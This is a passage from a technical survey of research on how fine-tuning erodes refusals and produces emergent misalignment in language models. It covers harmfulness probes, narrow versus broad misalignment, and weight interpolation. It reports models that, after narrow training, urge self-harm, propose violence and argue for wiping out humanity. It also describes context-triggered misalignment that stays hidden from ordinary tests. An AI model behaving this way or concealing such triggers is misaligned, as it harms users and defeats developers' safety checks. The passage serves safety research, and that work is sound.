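Guo and colleagues also tracked how fine-tuning changes the curvature of refusals. They measured each module's sharpness as the largest eigenvalue of its Fisher matrix. After training on 100 Alpaca examples, sharpness continued to fall in the middle layers of a safety-trained Llama model but rose 11.2-fold in an output matrix of the final layer. In a control model trained on science questions, sharpness measured on those questions rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix. They conclude that harmless training damages a narrow pathway near the output.

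However, the increase may be a symptom of lost refusals instead of a cause. The curvature estimate uses the gradient of the log-probability of a fixed refusal, and this gradient grows as the refusal becomes less likely. In the earlier single-weight model with refusal probability $p$, the gradient is $1-p$ and the estimated curvature is $(1-p)^2$. If $p$ falls from 0.95 to 0.83, the estimate rises from 0.0025 to 0.0289, more than 11-fold. This model doesn't explain why the middle layers became flatter, but it shows that the final-layer increase could partly reflect the same loss of refusals that a refusal test would measure.

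The result also comes from one kind of fine-tune, measured before and after training. To show that sharpness predicts loss of refusal, researchers would need to measure it across many fine-tunes, including some that kept their refusals, and check whether it correctly ranks them by how much refusal they lost.

### Harmfulness stays readable

Cao and colleagues ran that kind of test on the models' internal states. A chat model processes the user's request and then a few fixed tokens, called the chat template, that mark the start of its own turn. The researchers trained linear classifiers, or probes, to tell 432 harmful requests from 432 harmless ones using the aligned model's internal state at the last token of the request and at the last token of the template. They then applied the probes to every fine-tuned version without retraining them, using new requests.

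They measured *separation*, the distance between the average probe scores for harmful and harmless requests divided by the spread of the scores. *Retention* is the fine-tuned model's separation as a share of the original model's.

| Position | Retention where refusals weakened (median) | Retention where refusals held (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the request | 1.03 | 1.01 |
| Last token of the template | 0.38 | 0.87 |

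At the end of the request, the probe worked as well as before fine-tuning in all 138 fine-tunes, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests. At the end of the template, just before the answer begins, harmful requests had moved toward the harmless side, while harmless requests had stayed where they were. Fine-tunes that had raised compliance more retained less separation between the two (rank correlation −0.87). In each of the eight models, every fine-tune that had raised compliance by at least 10 points retained less separation than every fine-tune that hadn't.

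The measure also tracked refusal of individual requests. On its scale, the average harmless request scores 0 and the average harmful one scores 1. Fine-tuning one Llama model on Alpaca lowered the score of a request for tools to collect email addresses from 0.65 to 0.01, measured at the end of the template, and the model answered it. A request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model refused it.

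The distance the internal states moved was less informative. At the end of the template, they moved in every fine-tune. Even where refusals held, the median shift was 0.84 times the original gap between harmful and harmless requests. A probe for request length, which is unrelated to harm, also lost separation there. Fine-tuning evidently changes the states at this position in general, so a predictor has to isolate the part of the change that concerns harmful requests.

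A developer would need to calibrate the measure for each model. Qwen3-32B kept 57 to 76% of its separation in fine-tunes that raised compliance by 11 to 20 points, but Gemma-3-12B kept 42 to 50% in five fine-tunes that raised compliance by at most 8 points. The probes were also less accurate on requests from other collections. On those requests, the separation at the end of the request fell to a median of 84% in models with weakened refusals, so fine-tuning may reduce recognition of harm slightly more than the main results suggest.

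These results differ from those for compressed copies, whose refusal direction hardly moved even when refusals fell sharply. The difference may be partly due to how the change was measured. Cao and colleagues kept the direction fixed and measured how far apart the requests lay along it. That distance can shrink even if the direction stays the same.

### From recognition to refusal

The probe results suggest that a fine-tuned model can still recognize harmful requests but no longer refuses them. Guo and colleagues found similar evidence by converting each layer's internal states at the start of the answer into token scores. After fine-tuning on harmless data, the scores of refusal tokens still rose through the later layers, but the scores of compliance tokens rose earlier and higher.

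This would explain how a small update can cause a large change in behavior. Suppose a harmful request gives refusal a score of 5 and compliance a score of 3. Fine-tuning on examples that all begin with a direct answer could raise the compliance score to 6. The model then complies, even though whatever produced the refusal score is unchanged. A modest change at the start of the answer can break the link between recognizing a harmful request and refusing it, while the model's knowledge of what is harmful is spread more widely. Cao and colleagues leave open whether the change at the end of the template causes the loss of refusals or only accompanies it.

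The ease of recovery fits this account. According to Guo and colleagues, ten safety examples brought compliance back to 0% after training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting each reply with an apology, without changing any weights, lowered compliance from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another. But almost any language model would naturally continue an apology with a refusal, so this doesn't prove that the models recognized the harm. A few safety examples could also teach a model to refuse harmless requests. Guo and colleagues found that scores on general benchmarks mostly stayed stable after recovery, but those benchmarks don't count such refusals.

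It is less clear where the link breaks. Guo and colleagues replaced the fine-tuned model's internal state after its final layer with the state from the original model, which restored 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance scores. They conclude that the final layer is the main cause, but the replacement would restore most of the gap wherever the damage had occurred, because only the conversion into token scores comes after that layer. In Cao and colleagues' models, fine-tunes with weakened refusals began to differ from the others between 30% and 69% of the way through the layers.

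*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar split in WildGuard, a model that screens requests for other systems. After harmless fine-tuning, its refusal rate fell from 35% to 5%, but the separation between harmful and harmless requests rose slightly, from 0.97 to 1.01. In another screening model, Granite Guardian, refusals fell from 85% to 0% and the separation vanished, but the model's answers were incoherent, so it had probably stopped working altogether. The study tested three models on 20 harmful prompts each, so it is weak evidence for any general rule.

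### What each measurement needs

The measures most closely connected to refusals all use examples of harmful requests or answers, so they don't measure the weights alone.

| Measurement | Data it needs | Does the fine-tuned model have to run? |
|---|---|---|
| Weight distance | None | No |
| KL divergence on the new task | Prompts from the new task | Yes |
| Projection onto a danger direction | Harmful answers for a reference fine-tune | No |
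| Risk score for training examples | Harmful and safe answers for two reference fine-tunes | No, the score comes before training |
| Overlap score | Harmful prompts with safe answers | No |
| Late-layer sharpness | Harmful prompts with refusals | Yes |
| Frozen harmfulness probe | Harmful and harmless requests | Yes, once per request |

The studies used different models, training data and outcomes, so their figures can't be used to rank the measurements overall. Cao and colleagues' probe has the best evidence for predicting loss of refusal, since they tested it on many fine-tuned models that kept their refusals as well as many that lost them. It also takes less work than an ordinary safety test because the model only reads each request, without writing an answer that a second model must grade.

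The probe covers only the requests the developer gives it. It could miss a hidden trigger like the one Qi and colleagues trained into GPT-3.5 Turbo, because requests without the trigger may look normal at both positions. These studies also don't show that it would detect a broad shift in values that left ordinary refusals intact.

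## Narrow training that shifts values broadly

Fine-tuning can also make a model give malicious answers to harmless questions. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security flaws that were neither requested nor disclosed. The resulting model became malicious on subjects unrelated to code. It encouraged users to electrocute themselves, proposed violence as a quick source of money and argued for wiping out humanity (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, 2026). Betley and colleagues named this effect *emergent misalignment*.

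*Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of control model. One was trained on secure code, and the other on insecure code with a harmless educational reason given for it. Neither became broadly misaligned. The educational control shows that insecure code alone isn't enough to cause broad misalignment, and that the context in which the model learns to write it matters.

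In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to eight other subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Training on either kind of wrong answer made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, but training on correct answers did not.

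Emergent misalignment is more than a loss of refusals. Wang and colleagues found about as much of it in a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests as in the version with that training. In *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), fine-tuned models answered harmless questions maliciously but showed no strong change on a standard set of harmful requests. The two kinds of drift can still occur together, as in the overlap-score experiment, where small models trained on bad medical or financial advice also became more willing to answer harmful requests.

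The rate of misaligned answers varies widely with the training data. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on four datasets and then asked it eight general questions in three formats each. They counted an answer as misaligned if a language model rated it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Before training, 0.08% of the model's answers were misaligned.

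| Training data | General questions, after correct answers | General questions, after harmful answers | Questions from the training subject, after harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 1.3% | 4.0% | 51.6% |
| Medical advice | 0.0% | 19.8% | 51.7% |
| Legal advice | 0.3% | 25.3% | 22.7% |
| Security advice | 0.1% | 26.3% | 16.8% |

Each figure comes from a single training run. The insecure code dataset, which led to the discovery, had by far the weakest effect on this model's answers to general questions, even though the model learned to write insecure code well.

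### How small the update can be

Emergent misalignment can occur in small models and with small adapters. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner and colleagues produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. In their 14-billion-parameter models, 40% of answers were misaligned and 99% were coherent. A rank-1 LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix was enough to cause it. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, such an adapter has 8,192 trainable parameters.

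Larger adapters can also depend on a few parts of the model. Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, trained three copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with rank-32 adapters, one each on bad medical, financial and extreme sports advice. On 168 questions outside the training subject, the copies gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. The same three attention heads ranked among the five most influential in all three copies.

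Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model. On nine test questions, misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% for the medical copy, from 50.7% to 12.5% for the financial copy and from 41.7% to 11.1% for the sports copy. Replacing random heads in the same layers made much less difference. Nine questions is a small test, but much of the misaligned behavior seems to depend on a small part of the change.

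### Sudden or gradual

Reports differ on whether misalignment appears abruptly during training. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which rank-1 adapters learned the directions for misalignment within a narrow window of training steps. It also describes work by Arnold and Lörch, who found that gradient size peaked well before behavior changed. Developers could use such a peak as an early warning if it occurred reliably.

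Rao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice and found that how sharply the path of the adapter weights turned was not a reliable signal of misalignment. At each point, they compared the direction to the weights five steps earlier with the direction to the weights five steps later. The cosine between these directions is −1 on a straight path and rises as the path bends. It jumped at about step 200, but the jump didn't match the rise in misaligned answers. In later rounds of training, the cosine went up and down whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

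Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues compared many training runs in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) and mostly found that misalignment on other questions rose smoothly with how well a model fitted its narrow training data. A smooth change in weights can look sudden in a count of misaligned answers. If the log-odds of a misaligned answer rise in equal steps from −6 to −4, −2 and 0, the rate goes from 0.2% to 1.8%, 12% and 50%, so most of the increase comes in the last step.

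### Training a model to be bad at only one thing

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) showed in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* that a model can learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned on other topics, but that ordinary training doesn't produce this result. After ordinary training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, their model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

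Adding good advice on other subjects to the training data didn't produce a model that gave bad medical advice without becoming broadly misaligned. The model still became broadly misaligned when only one sixth of the data was bad medical advice. Removing the broad misalignment completely required diluting the bad advice about twelvefold, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time.

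They obtained the narrow solution by penalizing changes in the model's outputs on other subjects. Write $\mathcal{L}_{\text{med}}$ for the ordinary loss on the bad medical advice, $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $D_{\text{other}}$ for the average KL divergence between the original and new models on non-medical examples. Training then minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{med}}(\theta) + \lambda\, D_{\text{other}}(\theta, \theta_0),$$

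where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong enough penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

The penalty's effect depends on the text used to measure the divergence. Kaczér and colleagues used the harmful training examples, so their penalty also discouraged the narrow behavior. For medical advice, it cut misaligned answers to general questions from 19.8% to 1.6%, but it also cut bad answers to medical questions from 51.7% to 35.8%.

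A weaker penalty can hide the broad solution without removing it. Soligo and colleagues trained some models that gave no misaligned answers to the general questions at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight update. Scaling didn't have this effect with stronger penalties. A developer who tested only the unscaled update could therefore miss a harmful direction that further training along it would strengthen.

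### The broad solution is shorter and sturdier

Soligo and colleagues compared the broad and narrow solutions in three forms: a rank-32 adapter, a rank-1 adapter and a single vector added to the model's internal state. They applied each one at layer 24 of a 48-layer model. To separate an update's direction from its size, they scaled each solution to a range of norms and measured the loss on the bad medical advice at each norm.

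The broad solution reached a lower loss on the medical data than the narrow one did even at its best norm, and the broad solution usually had a smaller norm. This is surprising because the data contained only medical questions, so misalignment on other subjects couldn't directly improve the fit.

They also tested how well each solution withstood noise. If $x$ is a vector or matrix from the trained solution and $y$ is a random one perpendicular to it, the disturbed version is

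$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\; x + \varepsilon\, y .$$

When $y$ has the same length as $x$, this turns the solution without changing its length. At $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, $x'$ keeps 80% of its length along the original direction. At every noise level tested, the narrow solution's loss rose more than the broad one's. The narrow solution was also unstable when training continued on the medical data without the KL penalty. The vector and the adapters all moved back to the broad solution.

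One possible reason is that the narrow solution has to recognize medical questions, and even rare failures add a lot to the loss. Suppose a broadly misaligned model gives every answer in the training data a probability of 60%. A narrow model gives 90% to nine answers out of ten but mistakes the tenth question for a non-medical one and gives its answer only 1%. The narrow model has a higher average probability (81%) but also a higher average loss (0.56 compared with 0.51). However, a capable language model should recognize medical questions easily, so it isn't clear that these mistakes happen often enough to explain the difference.

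Wang and colleagues offer another reason, based on what the model learned before fine-tuning. They compared GPT-4o before and after training on wrong answers, using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal state into separate features. The feature that controlled misalignment most strongly also responded to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models better behaved. A model that already represents such characters may need only a small update to imitate one, and imitating one also makes bad medical advice more likely.

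### Why a distance penalty can favor the broad change

These measurements are a problem for developers who try to preserve behavior by keeping weight updates small. When the broad solution has both the lower loss and the smaller norm, no positive penalty on distance can give the narrow solution a lower total. Suppose the broad solution has a loss of 1.00 and a norm of 2, while the narrow solution has a loss of 1.05 and a norm of 3. Without a penalty, the broad solution's loss is lower by 0.05. Adding 0.1 times the squared norm to each loss brings the totals to 1.40 and 1.95, which widens the gap to 0.55.

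A very strong penalty would prevent the model from learning either behavior, which would be safe but defeat the purpose of fine-tuning. The example compares only two solutions, and nobody has reported an experiment that adds a weight-distance penalty to this setup. But the example is consistent with the spillover theorem in that the shortest update that fits new data isn't necessarily the one that changes least elsewhere.

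Soligo and colleagues found, however, that the broad solution's KL divergence from the original model was about twice the narrow solution's, on both medical and general questions. If the broad update is also two thirds as long as the narrow one, as in the example, it causes 4.5 times as much divergence per unit of squared length. In local theory, this means it lies along directions to which the model's outputs are more sensitive.

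Some measures of internal change do not work as penalties. Kaczér and colleagues tried penalizing the distance between the original and new models' internal states on the training examples. At the strength they chose, this had almost no effect. The medical model gave misaligned answers to 20.2% of general questions with the penalty and 19.8% without it.

### How robust the effect is

Rao and colleagues examine how easily emergent misalignment can be removed and brought back. They trained a model on risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then the risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to remove most of the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the second round.

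Wang and colleagues reported that about 120 examples of secure code repaired a GPT-4o model trained on insecure code, cutting its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Rao and colleagues showed that an apparently quick and lasting repair can depend on a surface feature of the new data. They used a different model and different data, so they didn't refute Wang and colleagues' result. Rao and colleagues also reproduced the original effect, so their evidence is more against its stability than its existence.

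Domingues and colleagues looked for problems in how researchers measure the effect. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, one run each, and tested eight kinds of bad behavior, including deception, discrimination and flattery of the user's opinions. They left out test questions on the training subject. Models start with different rates of bad behavior, so the team expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behavior to get worse. A rise from 50% to 75% scores 0.5.

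Average scores across all datasets and behaviors ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of general ability, so some of its score may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8-27B learned its training data but otherwise hardly changed. Domingues and colleagues suggest that its unusual architecture may have limited LoRA's effect, because the adapters left unchanged much of the machinery that mixes information between tokens.

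Rates on the original eight test questions predicted the average size of the change well, but not which behaviors changed. When two fine-tuned models had identical rates on those questions, their largest difference on any behavior was typically 0.28, about four times the measurement error. Training on insecure code produced an average rate of zero on the eight questions across the eight models but raised the discrimination score by 0.18, so a developer who saw only the usual single rate would have concluded that the training had done no harm.

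The broad change can also stay hidden until a particular context appears. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, Saxena (2026) trained three models only on harmful medical advice, and every training request included an instruction to put the answer between two formatting tags. The models later gave misaligned answers to 12.2 to 22.8% of general questions with that instruction, compared with at most 1% without it. A reworded instruction still triggered the behavior in the model Saxena tested, at about half the rate. The change was less hidden after training on financial advice, with 6 to 16% of answers misaligned even without the instruction.

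### Which data will cause it

The comparison of norms and losses helps explain why training settles on the broad solution when both solutions are available, but developers can't use it to predict which narrow datasets will have this effect. Soligo and colleagues mention a pre-registered survey in which experts failed to predict the effect.

Harmful content in the training data contributes to misalignment, but the amount needed varies. When Wang and colleagues mixed right and wrong answers, mild misalignment appeared with 25% wrong answers for health, but only with 75% for code. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted ones caused some. Changing the learning schedule didn't help much. On their larger sets of test questions, if one run fitted the training data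 better than another, it was at most about 5 points out of 100 better aligned.

The format of the training data also affects the strength of emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training examples but kept their content, for instance by turning bad medical advice into short programs. This reduced emergent misalignment by 52.5% on average across the models and datasets they tested.

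Li and colleagues predicted fairly well which questions would bring out misaligned answers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal state on each question lay from its average state on the training questions. Questions closer to the training data later drew more malicious answers, and the rank correlation between distance and maliciousness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from the best layer for each model, so predictions for single questions would be less accurate. A developer could use this distance to choose test questions, but it doesn't show whether a new dataset will cause misalignment at all.

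Watching for one known direction in a model's internal state isn't a dependable alternative. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on different kinds of bad advice converged on the same direction, but Li and colleagues found that this convergence didn't extend to insecure code. After they trained Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct on bad medical advice, 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered the rate to 1.3%, but removing the direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code raised it to 15.3%.

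Gradients link the training data to the misalignment more directly. Reddy and colleagues compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples with the gradients of a misaligned model's harmful answers. In a Mistral model, a randomly chosen insecure example matched the harmful answers better than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time. In a Qwen model the figure was 60.4%, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Both models were already misaligned, and the harmful answers were their own, so these figures don't show that the method could have predicted the misalignment before training.

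## Interpolation between models and linear mode connectivity

Another way to compare two models is to mix their weights in different proportions and test the mixtures. Let $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ be the weights of two models with the same architecture. The straight path between them consists of the weights

$$\theta_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_A + \alpha\,\theta_B, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1 .$$

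At $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. If $\theta_B$ is a fine-tuned version of $\theta_A$, then $\theta_\alpha$ is the original model plus a fraction $\alpha$ of the weight update.

The *loss barrier* is the most by which the loss along the path exceeds the average loss of the two endpoints:

$$B = \max_{\alpha}\, \mathcal{L}(\theta_\alpha) - \tfrac12\bigl[\mathcal{L}(\theta_A) + \mathcal{L}(\theta_B)\bigr].$$

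Two models are linearly mode connected if the loss barrier between them is about zero. The barrier is the highest loss on the straight line between their weights, minus the average of the losses at the two ends. Suppose the loss is 2.0 at the first model, 2.4 at the second, and 2.1, 2.3 and 2.5 at one quarter, one half and three quarters of the way from the first to the second. The highest of these losses is 2.5 and the average of the two ends is 2.2, so the barrier is 2.5 − 2.2 = 0.3.

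Other definitions give smaller numbers for the same path. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a weighted average of the endpoint losses from the loss at each point, which gives 0.2. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) counts only the rise above the worse endpoint's loss, which gives 0.1.

### Models that share a start

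Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) introduced the concept in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*. They partly trained an image classifier, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. They treated the copies as connected if the error barrier was below 2%. When they made the copies before any training, all but the smallest networks had large barriers, and error in the middle of the path rose to the level of random guessing. For the copies to end up connected, they had to be made at least 3% of the way through training for a small network that classified photographs, and 20% for a larger one trained on ImageNet.

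Fine-tuned copies of a model are usually connected because they share all of their pretraining. In *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned pairs of copies of T5, a language model. Performance held up along the path between two copies even when they had trained on separate halves of the data. It dropped sharply when the team instead trained adapters, small new modules whose weights started at different random values in each copy. The trained weights then had no common starting point.

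A similar problem can arise with LoRA if a developer averages each of the two low-rank factors separately across models. For example, the factor pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both multiply to an update of 1, but their average is (0, 0), which gives no update. Averaging the full updates avoids this.

Longer pretraining also seems to help. *Diffract* (2026) continued the pretraining of shared base models on different kinds of data, such as mathematics and instructions, and then mixed the resulting models. When the base model had seen 20 billion tokens, the mixtures scored below the straight line between the two endpoints' scores. They scored about on the line at 400 billion tokens and above it at 4 trillion.

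### Why independently trained models look disconnected

Two networks can compute the same function and still have a large barrier between them, because a network's hidden units can be in any order. Consider a network with two hidden units that computes

$$f(x) = \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x) = x .$$

The first unit's incoming and outgoing weights are both 1, and the second unit's are both −1. Swapping the units changes all four weights but leaves the function the same. Averaging the two versions makes all four weights zero, so the midpoint returns zero for every input. Elsewhere on the path, the output is $(1-2\alpha)^2 x$.

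A layer with $n$ hidden units has $n!$ such orderings. Transformers also have other symmetries, beyond this one and the rescaling described earlier. Attention heads can be in any order. Within a head, any invertible matrix $M$ can multiply the query weights if its inverse transpose multiplies the key weights, because

$$(XW_Q M)(XW_K M^{-\top})^\top = XW_Q W_K^\top X^\top ,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the token vectors. A similar exchange works between the value and output weights. One can even rotate the vectors that pass between layers, provided that every matrix that reads or writes them rotates to match and the normalization steps have no learned scaling of their own. Some position encodings rule out part of this freedom.

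Undoing the symmetries removes most of the barrier. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) trained two small GPT-2-style models separately. Plain averaging gave a barrier of 4.35. Reordering the parts of one model to match the other lowered it to 1.58, and using a broader set of symmetries lowered it to 0.41.

*Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, June 2026) extended this to models with a billion parameters. Li and Shen first matched the two models by comparing their weights, then used gradient descent to adjust the rotations and invertible matrices in both models to reduce the loss at randomly chosen points on the path. These adjustments don't change the function that either endpoint computes. The table gives the barriers between independently trained Pythia models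 on text from Wikipedia.

| Method | 14 million parameters | 160 million | 410 million | 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 9.89 | 6.28 | 4.99 | 4.60 |
| Matching by weights alone | 8.17 | 6.04 | 5.65 | 4.75 |
| Earlier learned matching, one model adjusted | 1.26 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Learned matching, both models adjusted | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.23 |

A barrier of 4.60 nats means perplexity at the worst point is about 100 times that of the endpoints, while a barrier of 0.23 nats means it is about 26% higher. The barrier stayed low for Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters but was much higher for OLMo-7B. Li and Shen suggest that training data, initialization or the course of optimization may explain the difference. Their method requires both models to have compatible architectures and vocabularies.

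A large raw barrier between two independently trained models is therefore weak evidence that they behave differently. The low barriers after alignment don't show that the models behave alike, because the method searched for a path along which text prediction stayed good. Pythia models have no safety training, so the experiment couldn't test whether refusals are preserved.

### Low loss with different behavior

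The loss is an average over a chosen dataset, and refusals may contribute very little to it. If 10 of 10,000 test texts are refusals and the loss on each rises by 5 nats, the average rises by only 0.005 nats.

If the dataset has no harmful requests, the loss can stay exactly constant while refusals change. *Flat oceans* (Lanzillotta and Hofmann, 2026) studies regions of weight space where a network's outputs on a given dataset stay the same. In the simplest case, some feature of a layer's input is zero for every example. The weights that multiply this feature can then change by any amount without affecting the outputs on that dataset. Units that are active on only some examples allow many more such changes. In one small image classifier, the weights could typically move about 300 times as far in these directions as in ordinary ones before the outputs changed noticeably.

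A refusal could depend on a feature that is active only on harmful requests. A feature this specific is probably rare in language models, where features overlap, but a connectivity test can miss a change in refusals even if the loss isn't exactly constant.

Behavior can also change along a connected path when the relevant prompts are common. Rofin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2022), in *Linear Interpolation In Parameter Space is Good Enough for Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 Large on positive movie reviews and another on negative ones. The interpolated models wrote as fluently as the two endpoints, with no barrier in perplexity, but their text became steadily more positive toward the positive endpoint. Measuring perplexity alone would have missed this change.

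Qin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned two copies of T5 on different datasets for the same task. Along the path between the two models, accuracy on the first dataset fell almost steadily while accuracy on the second rose. The interpolated models first lost the knowledge that was hardest to learn, much as compression breaks weak refusals before strong ones.

### Connectivity and the strategies models use

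A barrier can sometimes reveal a difference between models that ordinary tests miss. Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned many copies of the language model BERT, changing only the random seed, which set the data order and the final layer's starting weights. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, the copies had similar accuracy on ordinary test questions but formed two clusters, with barriers between models from different clusters.

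Models in one cluster tended to match words regardless of order, so they might infer "the cat scared the dog" from "the dog scared the cat." Models in the other cluster relied more on sentence structure. Models near the center of a cluster stayed there as training continued, so an early connectivity test could help predict a model's final strategy.

This is evidence against the assumption that models with the same starting point are always connected. It is less clear that connectivity captured anything that simpler measures would miss, because the clusters also differed somewhat in ordinary accuracy, and Euclidean distance between the models' weights behaved much like the connectivity measure.

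Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, tested the link between barriers and strategies in image classifiers. They trained the classifiers on images with an added small box whose position indicated the correct answer, then fine-tuned them on images without boxes. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned models usually stayed connected to the originals and still relied on the box. With large learning rates, a barrier appeared and the models stopped relying on the box.

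In one experiment, 60% of the original training images had boxes, and the fine-tuning data was 2,500 images without them. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, the model had an accuracy of 75.8% on images without boxes, but only 17.5% when the boxes were in random positions. Another method, which creates a barrier between the old and new models and encourages the new one to ignore the box, reached 74.1% without boxes and 73.4% with random ones. By analogy, a language model could keep a hidden trigger through fine-tuning on harmless data, and a flat path back to the original model would not show that the trigger was gone.

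Lubana and colleagues conjecture that if two models have no low-loss straight path between them, even after accounting for symmetries, they must rely on different features of the input. They prove this only for a simplified case with one hidden layer. They don't claim that connected models rely on the same features, and the movie-review models are connected but behave differently. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) compared which examples were classified correctly by connected and unconnected networks, and concluded that the ability to interpolate between networks is only loosely related to similar behavior.

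Curved paths are even less informative. Lubana and colleagues easily found simple low-loss curves between models that relied on the box and models that did not.

### Paths between safe and unsafe models

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning*, interpolated linearly between the weights of the pretrained Llama-2 7B and its chat version, then extrapolated beyond the chat version by half that distance. At each point they ran safe and unsafe instructions through the model and compared the internal activations. The separation between the two groups increased along the whole path, including beyond the chat model.

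However, they measured activations on this path, not refusals. The path also combines the effects of instruction training and safety training, so the increase in separation may not be due to safety training alone. On the same path, Peng and colleagues found that compliance stayed low around the chat model, even though the separation was still increasing there. Refusals can change abruptly while the activations change gradually, because the top token changes all at once.

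Jain and colleagues measured behavior more directly in small transformers trained on an artificial language with safe and unsafe instructions. They applied safety training in several ways, including supervised examples and unlearning, which lowers the probability of unwanted answers. The resulting models were all linearly connected. Jailbreaks gradually became less successful along the path from the supervised model to the unlearning model, while accuracy on safe instructions held steady.

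Harmful models can also be connected to each other. Arturi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behaviour*, compared models that became broadly misaligned after training on different narrow tasks. The weight updates pointed in similar directions, and mixtures of the models stayed coherent and broadly misaligned. The researchers conclude that training on the different tasks leads to the same directions in weight space.

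Harmful behavior persisting in the mixtures is better evidence for this than low loss would be, because models fine-tuned from the same starting point are usually connected by low-loss paths, whatever they learned. A low-loss path from a new fine-tune to a known misaligned model therefore shouldn't alarm a developer. A harmless fine-tune would probably have one too, and the misaligned behavior would have to fade somewhere along it. The shared directions may also not cover insecure code, which was the exception in Li and colleagues' tests.

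### Adding and subtracting weight differences

If behavior changes smoothly along a path, a developer can use the path to steer a model. Rofin and colleagues took the difference between their positive model $\theta^+$ and their negative model $\theta^-$ and added a multiple of it to the original GPT-2:

$$\theta_0 + \alpha\,(\theta^+ - \theta^-) .$$

Raising $\alpha$ made the text more positive without harming its fluency. For $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the results were almost identical to those from combining the token scores of the three separate models. Local theory predicts this because small weight changes have additive effects on the token scores.

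Subtracting two fine-tuned models also cancels changes they share, such as those from the training method. For a trait such as flattery, one can train one copy of a model to flatter and another to avoid it, subtract their weights, and check whether a new weight update points along the difference. This would avoid part of the problem with Wang and colleagues' danger and safety directions, which came from different training methods.

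Extrapolating past the endpoint can strengthen a behavior. When Jain and colleagues extended the supervised safety update beyond $\alpha = 1$ in their small transformers, the models resisted jailbreaks better and lost little accuracy on safe instructions. The same extrapolation didn't work for models trained with DPO or unlearning.

The effects of weight differences aren't always additive, however. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) copied parts of aligned language models into their unaligned counterparts. Copying the feed-forward (MLP) weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious prompts as copying only the attention weights. But adding more aligned blocks sometimes made the hybrid model refuse less.

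As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose the refusal score is the product of two weights, both 1 in the base model and both −2 in the aligned model. The score rises from 1 to 4 if both weights change, but falls to −2 if only one does. On the straight path between the two models, the score is $(1-3\alpha)^2$, which falls to zero at $\alpha = 1/3$ although both endpoints score above zero. Merging two models that refuse a request can therefore produce one that barely refuses it.

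### Measuring refusals along the path

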